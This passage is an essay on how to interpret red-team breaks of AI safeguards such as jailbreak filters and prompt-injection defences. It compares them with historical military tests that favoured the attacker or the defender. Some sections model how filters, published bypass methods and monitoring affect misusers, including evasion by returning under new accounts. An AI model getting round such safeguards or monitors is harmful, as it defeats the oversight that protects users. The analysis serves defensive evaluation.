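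Even so, they concede that filters can have practical value by blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This refutes the premise that effort prevents nothing, at least for filters. A defence can be ineffective by their standard and still stop many of the people who try to get past it.

Delay alone is less useful for an AI safeguard than for a cipher. An order to attack at dawn is useless to the enemy by noon, while instructions for making a poison will be just as useful next month. Delay still helps if the attacker loses interest or the developer fixes the weakness first. A company can change a hosted model or its filter overnight, and an attacker who was halfway through may have to start again, whereas an enemy who has recorded a coded message can work on it for years.

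The effort needed to break a safeguard can also deter people from trying, and a longer attack gives the company more chances to notice it. If a test left out monitoring, a break doesn't show how often the company would have caught the attacker.

Other layers of defence may stop an attacker who gets past the first. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 10%. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not stop their adaptive attacks, which suggests that the filters shared weaknesses. The same attack is less likely to get past a very different kind of layer, such as an identity check.

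### An invented example with 1,000 misusers

Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to misuse a chatbot. Of these, 900 would give up within an hour, 90 would work for at least ten hours but give up within three days, and ten would persist for a month. Breaking the safeguard takes anyone ten hours, so it stops the 900 and the other 100 get through. Without the safeguard, all 1,000 would get what they want immediately. A red team with a month to work would truthfully report that it broke this safeguard, even though the safeguard stops nine out of ten misusers.

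Whether that is a good result depends on who would cause the harm. The table assumes that the ten persistent people would cause a certain share of it, and that the other 990 would each cause an equal part of the rest.

| Share of harm from the persistent ten | Share of all harm that the safeguard prevents |
|---|---|
| 1% (everyone is equally dangerous) | 90% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.9% |

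The safeguard stops the same 900 people in every row. In the last row, it is nearly worthless, and making it much harder to break would hardly help. If a break took 100 hours, the safeguard would also stop the 90, since three days is only 72 hours. But the ten would still get through, and the share of harm prevented would rise only from 0.9% to 1%.

Monitoring changes this result a great deal. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of noticing and permanently banning an attacker in each hour of attempts. The attacker's chance of lasting ten hours is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, only three or four of the persistent ten would get through, and the harm prevented in the last row would rise from 0.9% to about 65%. A safeguard that takes ten hours to break can therefore reduce harm even from people who would never give up. Most of this benefit disappears if banned users can return under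 another name.

Suppose that one of the ten publishes the method, and that anyone can copy it in a few minutes. The safeguard then stops almost nobody, and even the 900 who would have given up within an hour can get past it. Monitoring doesn't help much either, because at the same rate of detection a six-minute attack carries only a 1% risk of a ban.

The damage from a published method of breaking a safeguard depends on how quickly the developer repairs it. Suppose that misusers arrive evenly through the year, and leave monitoring out of the calculation. If someone publishes a method after 30 days and the developer never repairs the safeguard, it stops about 74 people in the year, compared with 900 if no method is published. If each repair takes a week and someone publishes a new method 30 days after each one, the safeguard works for 30 days out of every 37 and stops about 730. The true number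 would be lower if people who had given up came back when they heard of a new method.

The example leaves out differences in skill. If the ten hours are a professional red team's time, a novice might need weeks or never succeed, and the safeguard would stop more people than assumed in the table.

### Why a test that every defence fails cannot rank defences

Suppose three safeguards take one minute, ten hours and 100 hours to break. Against the same 1,000 people, the first stops almost nobody, the second stops 900 and the third stops 990. A red team with a month to work breaks all three. If it reports only "broken" or "not broken", all three get the same result, and a developer can't use the report to choose between them. A test that every safeguard passes is just as uninformative. To rank safeguards, a test has to be one that some pass and others fail, or it has to record more detail than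 pass or fail.

Nasr and colleagues compared 29 test scenarios, and human contestants collectively broke all of them, so the defences cannot be ranked by whether anyone succeeded. The researchers also counted how many queries an automated search needed for its first success. Against one model, the median was 13 queries with no defence, 14 with a defence called Spotlighting and 46 with a filter called PIGuard. On this measure, Spotlighting added almost nothing, while PIGuard more than tripled the number of queries.

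Even these numbers are a doubtful basis for ranking the defences. The medians leave out every scenario in which the search failed within 800 queries, so they understate the strength of a defence that often held out. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to compare defences. They set out to show that published tests had been too weak, and the order in which the defences broke didn't matter for that purpose.

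### When one break is decisive

If the developer claimed that nobody could break the safeguard, one break proves the claim false, no matter who broke it or how long they took, as long as others can reproduce the result. Losing that claim can have large consequences even if the safeguard still stops most attackers. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent read incoming e-mail and send replies without supervision because the vendor promised that prompt injection was impossible. After one successful injection, the hospital no longer has a reason to leave the agent unsupervised.

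A break is also close to decisive if the method takes little effort to use and is reusable, and the developer can't fix the weakness quickly. A red team can check the effort by giving its written instructions to a novice and timing how long they take. The effort of discovering the method matters much less, because only the discoverer has to make it. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the method will keep working on them. A break is less decisive if the attack takes a lot of work and has to start afresh for each request, because every attacker must repeat that work each time.

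In the remaining case, the harm is so grave that one successful attack is too many. In 1944 Germany attacked England with V-1 flying bombs. According to Time's *World Battlefronts Battle of England The Score for Robots*, a report of official figures, about 8,000 launches in 80 days led to 2,300 hits on British targets and 5,817 deaths, or roughly 2.5 deaths for each bomb that arrived. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), an early study of nuclear strategy, discusses the defenders' best day, 28 August, when they shot down 97 of 101 approaching bombs and four reached London. This was an excellent result against ordinary explosives, but it would have been a disaster if the four had carried atomic warheads.

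A defence that stops 96% of such attacks is worthless only if the first few successful attacks do all the possible damage. If each successful attack does separate damage, stopping 97 out of 101 prevents a lot of harm, although the harm from the other four may still be intolerable.

The number of capable attackers matters too. Suppose that ten attackers each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, and that a single success causes the whole catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 99.9%. A safeguard that halves each attacker's chance to 25% lowers that risk only to 94%. Against one attacker, the same safeguard would cut the risk from 50% to 25%. A break by a team that resembles these attackers shows that their chance of success is not close to zero. If there are many such attackers, the break is reason enough not to rely on the safeguard alone.

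## How did military tests that favoured the attacker misjudge defences?

Armed forces have often tested a defence on terms that favour the attacker, and a later war has sometimes shown whether they read the result correctly. In 1921 American airmen sank an empty battleship at anchor, and many people concluded that battleships were obsolete. British exercises between the world wars seemed to confirm that nothing could stop a bomber. In 2004 Indian pilots beat a small group of American fighters in mock combat, and supporters of newer American fighters took this as a reason to buy them. All these conclusions went beyond what the exercises had measured.

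### The bombing of the *Ostfriesland*, 1921

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, assistant chief of the US Army's Air Service, wanted an air force independent of the Army and the Navy and argued that aircraft had made battleships obsolete. The Navy, which opposed him, had acquired several German warships after the First World War and had to destroy or disarm them by August 1921. It invited the Army to join in bombing them off the coast of Virginia. The largest was the battleship *Ostfriesland*.

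The two services disagreed about the purpose of the bombing. According to the conference minutes in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, Captain Kurtz of the Navy wanted to learn the effect of the explosives, not to try out tactics. Observers would therefore board the ship between attacks to record the damage. Mitchell wanted to attack as he would in war.

Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, an account by the naval captain who commanded the aircraft, quotes the observers' own list of conditions that had helped the airmen:

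- The ship lay at anchor.
- It had no crew to repair damage and keep it afloat.
- No guns fired at the aircraft, and no fighters protected the ship.
- A line of destroyers showed the pilots the way.
- The weather was good, because the organisers postponed attacks when it was not.
- The aircraft bombed from very low altitudes.

Most of these conditions handicapped the defender rather than making the attacker unrealistically strong. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog critical of Mitchell, adds that souvenir hunters from a tug had opened most of the watertight doors, so water could spread between compartments. But some rules hampered the airmen. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008), which takes Mitchell's side, points out that the Navy barred torpedoes, allowed only two hits with the heaviest bombs and chose a site that was a two-hour round trip from the bombers'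 airfield.

On 20 July the aircraft dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds, and 13 hit. Johnson records little damage from the hits, but bombs that exploded in the water nearby opened leaks, and by morning the stern was three feet lower. The next day, three hits from bombs of about 1,000 pounds did no vital damage. Mitchell's crews then attacked with 2,000-pound bombs. He had told them to aim for the water beside the ship because he expected an explosion there to damage the hull more than one on deck. The *Ostfriesland* turned over and sank 22 minutes after the first of these bombs fell.

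In a harder trial three weeks earlier in the same series, Navy seaplanes had to find the old battleship *Iowa*, which the Navy steered by radio, and hit it with dummy bombs. According to a naval aviation chronology on HistoryCentral, aircraft found the ship in just under two hours within an area of 25,000 square miles. By Johnson's count, only two of 80 bombs hit, or 2.5%, compared with 25% on the first day against the *Ostfriesland*.

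Critics of air power emphasized this contrast, but Johnson explained much of it. He calculated that 15 of the 80 bombs, or 19%, would have hit a ship as large as the *Ostfriesland*. The seaplanes had also bombed from 4,000 feet, twice the height used in the other tests. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 2* (2019) adds that most of the misses fell around the bow, which suggests that the pilots had overestimated the ship's speed, an error that practice could correct. But the *Iowa* was moving at only six knots, when a battleship of the time could reach about 20, and nobody was shooting at the seaplanes. The trial therefore did not show how hard it would be to hit a fast ship that fought back.

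Mitchell concluded that ships of every kind, including the most modern battleships, "can be destroyed easily by bombs dropped from aircraft". *Aviation in the U.S. Army*, an official history, also quotes his view that bombs were by far the most effective means of destroying them. The Joint Army and Navy Board, which advised both services, decided that aircraft had added to the dangers facing battleships but had not made them obsolete. According to JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021), the board also warned that darkness, fog and bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find their targets. Some naval officers went further, maintaining in The Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921) that the *Ostfriesland* would have survived "practically uninjured" under war conditions.

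The Second World War proved Mitchell right that aircraft could sink battleships. On 29 November 1941, the programme for the Army-Navy football game had a picture of the battleship *Arizona*, with the boast that bombs had never sunk a battleship. Eight days later, Japanese aircraft sank the *Arizona* at its moorings in Pearl Harbor. Three days after that, they sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* at sea, although both ships were manoeuvring and firing back.

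The war did not support Mitchell's claims about how easily aircraft could sink warships or which weapon would do it. Torpedoes sank the two British ships, and an armour-piercing bomb destroyed the *Arizona* by setting off its ammunition. Neither weapon was used to sink the *Ostfriesland*. The Navy had barred torpedoes, and Naval Gazing reports that the organisers cancelled a planned test of armour-piercing bombs because low cloud would have kept the bombs from gaining enough speed. An exercise soon after the tests gave the Navy a better clue. Johnson recalls in his memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* (1959), that a torpedo squadron attacked four battleships steaming at 17 knots and made "a fine score" with practice torpedoes.

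Johnson had also heard that high-flying Japanese bombers never hit an American warship under way, and that dive bombers, torpedo planes and suicide pilots did the damage. This is hearsay from a Navy partisan, but the 1921 tests don't contradict it, because low cloud kept the bombers from trying high-altitude attacks. Johnson adds that anti-aircraft fire seldom brought down high-flying aircraft in pre-war tests, but became very effective once guns had electronic aiming and shells that exploded near their target. *H053.1 End of the Imperial Japanese Navy* (Cox, 2020) describes air attacks on Japanese naval bases in July 1945 as "a formidable prospect" because of the guns on the ships and on shore, even though lack of fuel had immobilised what remained of the fleet in port.

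Mitchell wrongly inferred from the sinking of an undefended ship that a defended one would be easy to sink. According to Johnson, the Navy already knew that aircraft could sink any ship if they bombed it for long enough. If so, the sinking was to be expected and was only weak evidence that a defended battleship would be easy to sink.

The Navy made its own mistake a few years later. In 1924 it tested the unfinished battleship *Washington*, whose hull had much better protection against underwater explosions. Naval Gazing reports that the ship, with no crew aboard, stayed afloat for three days after three charges simulating bombs and two simulating torpedoes. Time's *Direct Hits* describes a report in which the Navy's General Board used such tests to argue that aircraft were no serious menace to battleships. The *Washington* result was good evidence that a modern hull could withstand five charges,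 but it did not show how many a determined enemy would deliver.

### British air exercises before radar

People soon repeated the *Ostfriesland* result without mentioning the test's conditions. In 1935 Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, complained that a speaker in the House of Commons had given the impression that the ship sank in three minutes. According to the newspaper report *Naval Warfare*, he pointed out that these were the last three minutes of a two-day experiment. By then many people in Britain feared that bombers would be just as unstoppable over cities.

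From the late 1920s the Royal Air Force held large exercises in which bombers flew mock raids on London and other targets while fighters tried to intercept them. Nobody fired live ammunition, so umpires had to judge who would have shot down whom. The exercises could measure how often the fighters found the bombers in time, but not how many bombers the fighters would destroy, how well the survivors would aim under fire, or how long an air force could bear the losses.

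The defenders were handicapped mainly by late warning of raids, not by a rule of the exercise. Observers on the ground tracked aircraft by eye and ear, and large concrete mirrors on the coast picked up the sound of engines only a short distance out to sea. Fighters therefore had little time to take off and climb to the bombers' height, and keeping patrols in the air instead used up fuel and pilots. Some bombers were also as fast as the fighters. The Hawker Hart, a light bomber that entered service in 1930, could outrun most of the aircraft meant to catch it. The fighters intercepted many raids, especially by day, but missed many others.

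In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and senior member of the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He concluded that the only defence was to bomb the enemy harder. The exercises contributed to this belief, as did many Londoners' memories of the German air raids of the First World War. An exercise in which bombers repeatedly reached London did nothing to dispel it, and the Royal Air Force gave priority to bombers for most of the 1930s.

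In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal it miles away. The government then built a chain of radar stations along the coast. The air force learned to use the radar reports quickly, with staff at a central headquarters comparing them and passing them on to controllers, who directed the fighters by radio. By 1940 the fighters were also much faster, and they no longer had to search the sky or patrol all day in case a raid came.

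In the summer of 1940, many German bombers got through Britain's defences in daylight, but so many failed to return that by autumn the German air force had moved most of its bombing to the night. Baldwin's phrase was still close to the truth at night, because fighters seldom found the bombers until the spring of 1941, when better radar in aircraft and on the ground began to help. The raids killed tens of thousands of civilians.

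Believers in the bomber made two separate mistakes, one of which was to assume that a weakness of the defence in 1932 would last. The exercises may have fairly shown what fighters could do that year, but they tested a defence without radar, which had been added by 1940.

The other mistake was to treat getting through the defences as winning. Suppose fighters shoot down one bomber in 20 on every raid. In an exercise, the defence would look like a failure because 95% of the bombers got through. But if the attacker can't replace its losses, only about 36% of its bombers will be left after 20 raids. Peacetime exercises don't show this effect because every bomber returns to base.

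### Cope India, 2004

In February 2004 the American and Indian air forces held their first joint air combat exercise in more than 40 years, at Gwalior in central India. About 150 airmen came from Alaska with F-15 fighters, and the stated aims were mutual understanding and future cooperation (Badger, *Cope India 04 begins*, a US Air Force news release). AIN (2006), an aviation news service, describes missions in which the F-15s defended the Gwalior base against Indian attack aircraft and their fighter escorts.

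The Americans had brought only six F-15Cs. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2004) says they agreed to fight outnumbered three to one at India's request, and The Aviationist's *Cope India* (2014) gives the typical numbers as six against up to 18. None of the six had the newest radar, although other F-15Cs in the same wing did. According to StrategyPage, the commanders left those jets at home because they needed extra maintenance.

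The accounts disagree about how much the exercise restricted the American missiles. The F-15's main long-range weapon, the AMRAAM, has its own radar, which lets the pilot turn away after firing. StrategyPage says that the rules limited the missile to about 32 kilometres and did not let it use that radar, so the F-15 had to guide it. The Aviationist says that the Americans could not simulate any shots beyond visual range. On either account, the Americans lost much of their usual advantage at a distance.

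The Aviationist adds that India sent its most experienced pilots against an ordinary American squadron of mixed experience. This is plausible, since Gwalior was the centre of the Indian air force's operational training and testing. Reports also differ on the main Indian fighter. AIN calls it the Su-30MKI, with the latest Russian radar, but an official photograph caption from the exercise, Brown's *Planes over water*, calls it the Su-30K, an earlier and less advanced version.

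The figure usually quoted for the outcome is poorly sourced. St. John (2004) reports in *Popular Mechanics* that the US Air Force classified the results. He traces the claim that the Americans lost nine engagements out of ten to the British media, who attributed it to an unnamed congressman. Ten years later, a headline in *The Aviationist* reported a "9:1 kill ratio" for India, which is a different measure, because a side can lose nine engagements out of ten without losing nine aircraft for every one it shoots down.

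Even a true ratio of that kind would be weaker evidence about the aircraft than it seems. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of combat during the First World War in which each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. For two sides with equally good aircraft and starting numbers *A* and *B*, the quantity *B*² − *A*² stays constant. With six aircraft against 18, it is 324 − 36 = 288. When the smaller side has lost all six, the larger side still has √288, or about 17, so it has lost about one. Equal aircraft and equal pilots would therefore produce a loss ratio of about six to one. To break even, each of the six would have to be nine times as effective as each of its opponents. Real air combat is less tidy, but the model shows how much of a lopsided loss ratio can come from numbers alone.

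Fulghum (2004) wrote in *Indian 'Scare'*, an October article in *Aviation Week*, that some people in Congress and the Pentagon were using the defeat to renew their call for two new stealth fighters, the F/A-22 and the F-35. They argued that the F-15 was no longer good enough. But the Americans could easily have lost on the exercise's terms even if the F-15 was still an excellent fighter. The commander of the American wing, quoted in The Aviationist, attributed the outcome to the Indians' more advanced tactics. If he was right, better training or sending the newer radars that the wing already had might have helped at much less cost.

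Supporters of the new fighters could reply that American pilots might well be outnumbered in a real war near an enemy's coast, so the odds were unfavourable but not necessarily unrealistic. That argument does not justify the limits on the missiles, because no enemy could impose them. The Air Force could have tested whether it needed new aircraft by repeating the engagements at the same odds, with the missile limits lifted and the newer radars fitted. No war has since tested the F-15 against these Indian aircraft, so nobody knows how the same pilots would have done with all their weapons.

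### Learning from a defeat on unfavourable terms

A commander who loses an exercise on unfavourable terms needs to know which terms caused the defeat. A single trial rarely shows this, but a series of trials can if the organisers change one condition at a time. In 1921 the Navy tested bombing against both an anchored ship and a moving one, but the two trials also differed in bombing height, ship size, bombs and crews, so nobody could tell how much of the difference in hits came from the ship's movement.

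The *Ostfriesland* sank after about 60 bombs, with no guns, fighters or crew to protect it. Those defences would have raised the number of bombs needed, but torpedoes would have lowered the number of weapons needed. Nobody in 1921 knew which effect was larger, so nobody could adjust the result to estimate how many aircraft it would take to sink a defended battleship.

Officers who disliked the result accurately listed the test's unfair conditions. But some of them also concluded that the ship would have survived a real attack almost unharmed, and the test didn't support that either. To justify that conclusion, they would have needed a trial in which a moving battleship, with a crew aboard and its guns firing, held off a determined air attack.

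## How did military exercises that favoured the defender misjudge defences?

In peacetime nobody may drop real bombs on a manned ship, so in a trial with the crew aboard and the guns firing, umpires have to judge what the weapons would have hit, as they did in the British air exercises. They usually work from written rules that set, for example, how many aircraft a battery of guns shoots down or the range at which a gun can stop a tank. If the rules favour the defender, the defence looks better than it is.

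Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell reported on one such exercise in the United States Fleet's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932). He wrote that a manoeuvre demonstrates timing, movement, and how well people and equipment hold out, but that somebody has to estimate the damage to targets. The time that Clymer and colleagues would add to a red-team member's score for each account ban is also an estimate.

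### Yarnell's raid on Oahu, 1932

In February 1932 the US Army and Navy held Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 in Hawaii. In the imagined war, an enemy called Black had captured Oahu, the island with the Pearl Harbor naval base, and an American force called Blue had to take it back. Yarnell, who commanded Blue's aircraft carriers, was therefore attacking an island that his own country defended in real life. According to the Joint Board's *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, the plan given to the umpires, the exercise was meant to measure both how effective such an attack would be and whether Oahu's defences could repel it. The plan also gave the defenders a warning, since Black's commander knew that Blue's fleet had sailed from the West Coast on 1 February and that Oahu was probably its objective.

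Before dawn on Sunday 7 February, in squalls and a rough sea, the carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington* launched about 150 aircraft from 40 miles off the northern tip of the island. Fighters attacked two airfields, Wheeler Field and Luke Field, the latter on an island in the middle of Pearl Harbor. Bombers attacked Schofield Barracks, an Army post. The aircraft met little opposition, and all of them returned to their carriers.

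The defenders had made some preparations, however. They had scattered many of their aircraft among small outlying fields and left dummies at Luke Field, where some of Yarnell's pilots wasted ammunition on them. Fifteen bombers dropped 45 imaginary bombs on an ammunition depot, but Black had already moved the ammunition.

The umpires ruled that Blue had lost 26 of the 139 aircraft they counted in the raid. They also ruled the *Saratoga* 19% damaged, after a submarine signalled that it had fired two torpedoes at the ship from 2,500 yards. The heaviest losses came on 10 February, in Yarnell's third raid. He had 56 fighters available that morning. The umpires deducted 16 for air combat losses and ruled that a bomb had wrecked the *Saratoga*'s flight deck. That evening the Chief Umpire announced that Blue had three fighters left. Sixteen losses would have left 40, and Yarnell's report contains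 no explanation for the other 37.

War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, says the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers but credited them with little damage to installations on shore. Yarnell thought both rulings were wrong. In his view, the first raid would have made Luke Field useless for servicing aircraft, and Blue would have had undisputed control of the air by the end of the third. He called the losses to anti-aircraft fire "unduly severe". He explained that umpires often have to rule on incomplete information to keep an exercise moving, and that their rules can have effects nobody foresaw.

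A safety rule had also helped the defenders. Yarnell wrote that the carriers had to launch much closer to the island than they would have in war, which brought them into waters where Black's submarines were waiting. The strong wind then forced them to slow to six to ten knots while aircraft took off and landed. So the safety rule, as well as the strength of the defence, may have contributed to the torpedo damage to the *Saratoga*.

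But Yarnell's figures were also estimates, based on the First World War, target practice and the opinions of officers who worked with aircraft every day and had reason to think well of their own weapons. A neutral reader in 1932 could not have known whether his estimate of the damage or the umpires' was more accurate. The exercise did show, without relying on the umpires' judgement, that two carriers could approach Oahu at night and put their aircraft over its airfields at dawn, even though the defenders expected an attack.

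Despite that finding, the umpires doubted that anyone could attack Oahu from the air, against strong defending aircraft, without risking damage to the carriers and heavy losses among the attacking planes, according to American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026).

### What the popular story gets wrong

The exercise's records conflict with several parts of the common story of the raid, in which the Navy chose to ignore a rehearsal for the Japanese attack of December 1941.

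Many accounts place the raid in Fleet Problem XIII, a naval exercise later in the same season. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum dates Fleet Problem XIII to March and April 1932, while War Room dates both exercises to February.

The website Station HYPO describes low-level bombing of battleships at anchor, and American Heritage also describes Yarnell's aircraft attacking ships in the harbour. But Yarnell's detailed list of targets includes no ships in the harbour, and Black, the defending side, had no battleships because the Joint Board had assigned all four battleship divisions in the exercise to the attackers. American Heritage also says, without giving a source, that the defenders persuaded the umpires to count 45 aircraft as hit. The figure in Yarnell's report is 26.

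Station HYPO adds that the War Department pressured the umpires, who then reversed their decision and declared the defenders the winners. Yarnell criticised the rulings freely but mentioned no reversal. A later report in Time's *ARMY & NAVY* says that the 1932 games "saw the capture of Hawaii", which would be hard to reconcile with a victory for the defenders.

In December 1941 six Japanese carriers sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. They sank or damaged all eight battleships there and lost 29 aircraft and no carriers. The umpires of 1932 had doubted that an attack could succeed with few losses against strong defending aircraft. Pearl Harbor was a poor test of that judgement, because most of the defending aircraft never left the ground. The United States was at peace, whereas the defenders in the 1932 exercise knew they were at war and that a fleet was on its way. The Japanese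 also had three times as many carriers as Yarnell, and better aircraft.

American officers had not forgotten the danger either. In a joint estimate reproduced in the Army Air Corps Museum's *Naval Air Station Letter 31 March 1941* (1941), the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii warned that a sudden raid on the ships and bases at Oahu might cripple American operations in the western Pacific for a long time. The failure of 1941 had more to do with a lack of readiness than with a failure to recognise the danger.

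Yarnell didn't predict the Japanese attack. He wrote in 1932 that an enemy would most likely set up air bases on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He doubted that any nation would have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences when it had other means. His view on this point was closer to the umpires' than to his later admirers', and events proved him wrong.

Navy umpires could also give carriers full credit. In a January 1929 exercise off Panama, 70 aircraft from the *Saratoga* surprised the canal's defenders. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the umpires judged two locks destroyed and the canal unusable, and counted no attacking aircraft as lost to enemy action. So a refusal to believe in air power can't by itself explain the Navy's harsh rulings of 1932.

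### Tanks and anti-tank guns, 1941

In the autumn of 1941 the US Army held the largest manoeuvres in its history, first in Louisiana and then in the Carolinas. German tanks had overrun France the year before, and the Army wanted to know how to stop them. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who directed the manoeuvres, already favoured anti-tank guns. He thought it wasteful to fight tanks with tanks when a gun that cost a fraction as much could do the job, and he wanted to mass the guns in mobile units that could rush to wherever enemy tanks broke through.

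No one could fire real shells in the manoeuvres, so umpires decided each fight between a tank and a gun. The Army's umpire rules of the period counted a 37-millimetre anti-tank gun as effective against light tanks at up to 1,000 yards and against medium tanks at up to 500. They also counted a heavy machine gun as effective against light tanks at 1,000 yards, although its bullets could pierce only about an inch of armour even at close range. Umpires ruled an anti-tank gun lost when a tank reached it. Mortars, cannon and infantry could also silence a gun, but American armoured units had few infantry.

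An invented example shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose five light tanks drive at a single gun from 1,000 yards away at 15 miles an hour. They need about two and a quarter minutes to reach it. If the gun knocks out one tank every 30 seconds and the tanks can't damage it from a distance, it stops four of the five before the last one runs over it. Now suppose each remaining tank has a 20% chance of destroying the gun in each half-minute, and the gun must survive a half-minute to knock out a tank. The gun's chance of surviving the first half-minute is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Over all four half-minutes, it knocks out an average of about 0.6 tanks, compared with four when the tanks couldn't damage it from a distance.

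The guns did very well in the manoeuvres. Major General Jacob Devers, who commanded the Army's tank force, said his side had been "licked by a set of umpire rules", according to the historian Christopher Gabel's *Seek, Strike, and Destroy* (1985), a history of the units that the Army later built around such guns.

Devers had an obvious interest in saying so, and the neutral observers gave a different explanation. According to Gabel, they noticed that the armoured units had attacked in small groups, one after another. Observers repeatedly blamed high tank losses on a lack of infantry. One report attributed the success of an experimental anti-tank battalion to its energetic commander and the other side's misuse of tanks, rather than to higher headquarters having a sound idea of how to use the battalion.

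The two explanations are compatible. Unsupported tanks would also have suffered against guns in a real battle, and a rule that prevented tanks from destroying guns at a distance would have made their losses worse. The manoeuvres could not separate the two effects because the umpires applied the same rules throughout. The Army would have had to repeat an engagement with the tanks properly supported by infantry, and then score it again under rules that let the tanks shoot back.

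Either explanation was a reason not to expect the guns to do as well against the German army, which used tanks together with infantry and artillery. The Armored Force learned more from losing the manoeuvres than the guns' supporters learned from winning. Embarrassed by its defeat, it reorganised its divisions to include a higher proportion of infantry, while the supporters took the result as confirmation of their views. In the last days of November 1941, as the manoeuvres in the Carolinas were ending, the War Department ordered a centre to be set up for a new kind of unit, the tank destroyer battalion. It had been planning such units since the spring, so the manoeuvres strengthened an existing plan.

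The new force adopted the motto "Seek, Strike, Destroy", and its 1942 manual called for offensive action by battalions held in reserve. The doctrine worked badly in Tunisia, where the battalions first fought in strength. Some crews took the manual to mean that they should chase tanks, in half-tracks too thinly armoured to withstand German guns. Some commanders split the battalions up along the front. At El Guettar in March 1943, one battalion helped to stop a German armoured division, much as the doctrine intended, but lost most of its guns.

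The Army's ground forces command demanded a new manual. Gabel reports that General Andrew Bruce, who ran the tank destroyer centre, had a revision ready by May 1943, but that his centre, the ground forces command and the War Department took more than a year to agree on a text. Bruce maintained that the trouble was mostly a misunderstanding of words, and that the motto had always meant vigorous scouting and then destruction by gunfire. Gabel thinks the doctrine itself was fundamentally flawed and that its leaders would not admit it.

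Tank destroyers knocked out many tanks in France and Germany, and their guns gave infantry valuable support. But the Germans seldom attacked with the large masses of tanks that the doctrine assumed, so commanders usually attached tank destroyer battalions to infantry divisions instead of holding them in reserve. Soon after the war, the Army abolished the separate tank destroyer force and relied on tanks to fight other tanks.

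### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, computers did much of the scoring in Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that combined simulated forces with real troops. The US military's Joint Forces Command ran it at a cost of $250 million. According to Hanson (2016) in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a study written at an Army staff college, the command wanted to test a new concept called Rapid Decisive Operations against a determined adversary. Blue, the American side, was to use this plan to attack and defeat a much weaker country in the Middle East, which Red would defend. But Blue's fleet also had to defend itself, and that defence failed on the first day.

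Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. He struck first, with missiles and small boats, and sent orders by motorcycle messenger instead of radio so that Blue could not intercept them. By Hanson's account, Red sank most of a vastly superior American fleet. The umpires then "floated" the ships again and restarted the game so that the participants could meet their other training objectives.

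In the second run, the umpires restricted Red's moves much more tightly, and in one phase they did not allow Red to contest Blue's landing from the sea. They also bypassed Van Riper by giving orders for his forces to his chief of staff. Van Riper eventually stepped down as Red's commander and later called the exercise "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove".

The organisers replied that Van Riper had gone beyond his role. He had expected "free play", in which each side does as it likes within the rules, while they had a training programme to complete. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, later regretted the conflict over free play, and senior officials continued to deny that anyone had improperly influenced the game. But Hanson reports that Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue and had lost the ships, defended Van Riper's unconventional methods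 and said there was something to learn from them.

Some people who defend the restart argue that Red won the first time partly because the simulation was unrealistic. They say that peacetime limits on the exercise placed the ships too close to shore, that the computer model did not properly represent the ships' missile defences, that Red's small boats carried weapons too heavy for real boats of that size, and that its motorcycle messengers delivered orders faster than real ones could have. These claims are mostly second-hand and vary in detail, so it is hard to say how much each alleged flaw contributed. Even if only the claim about missile defences is right, the number of ships sunk is a poor guide to what would happen to a real fleet.

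The first day would still have some value. A thinking opponent, Van Riper, decided to strike before Blue was ready, and his decision surprised Blue's staff whatever the computer did with the missiles afterwards. That was a good reason to study what such a surprise attack could do to a fleet near a hostile coast.

The second run was even less of a test, because Red was not allowed to oppose the landing. Blue's troops would have got ashore whether Blue's concept was good or bad. A successful landing therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it gave no evidence about the concept. To test the fleet's defences properly, the organisers would have had to correct the faults in the simulation, return the ships to their starting positions and let Red attack again as it chose.

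The invasion of Iraq the following year did not settle the argument. Iraq never attacked the American fleet the way Red had. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's main force, was quoted as saying that this was not the enemy his troops had war-gamed against. Critics used the remark against the whole concept but, according to Hanson, took it out of context.

### Umpires and the people who appoint them

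In each of these exercises, people with a stake in the outcome had some influence over the scoring, but the evidence that they used it to protect their plans is stronger for some exercises than for others.

The Hawaiian exercise had the most careful division of roles. The Army and the Navy each supplied a chief umpire, and an Army officer was senior umpire on Black's side. But the Joint Board let the admiral who commanded Blue and the naval commander on Black's side each choose the umpires aboard their own ships. The Navy Department's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931) made the Commander in Chief of the US Fleet the Navy's chief umpire and had the General Board, which had argued in the 1920s that aircraft were no serious menace to battleships, supply the senior umpire for Blue. None of this proves that anyone ruled dishonestly, and the Navy's interests were mixed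 because it also had a reason to want its own attack to succeed.

The conflict of interest was clearer in 1941, when McNair's headquarters ran manoeuvres that tested an idea he was promoting, under rules that favoured it. He may well have believed the rules were realistic, since the Army had no combat experience with its new guns. Joint Forces Command had the most direct control in 2002, when it both developed the concept and ran the game, and the restrictions on Red came after Red had won.

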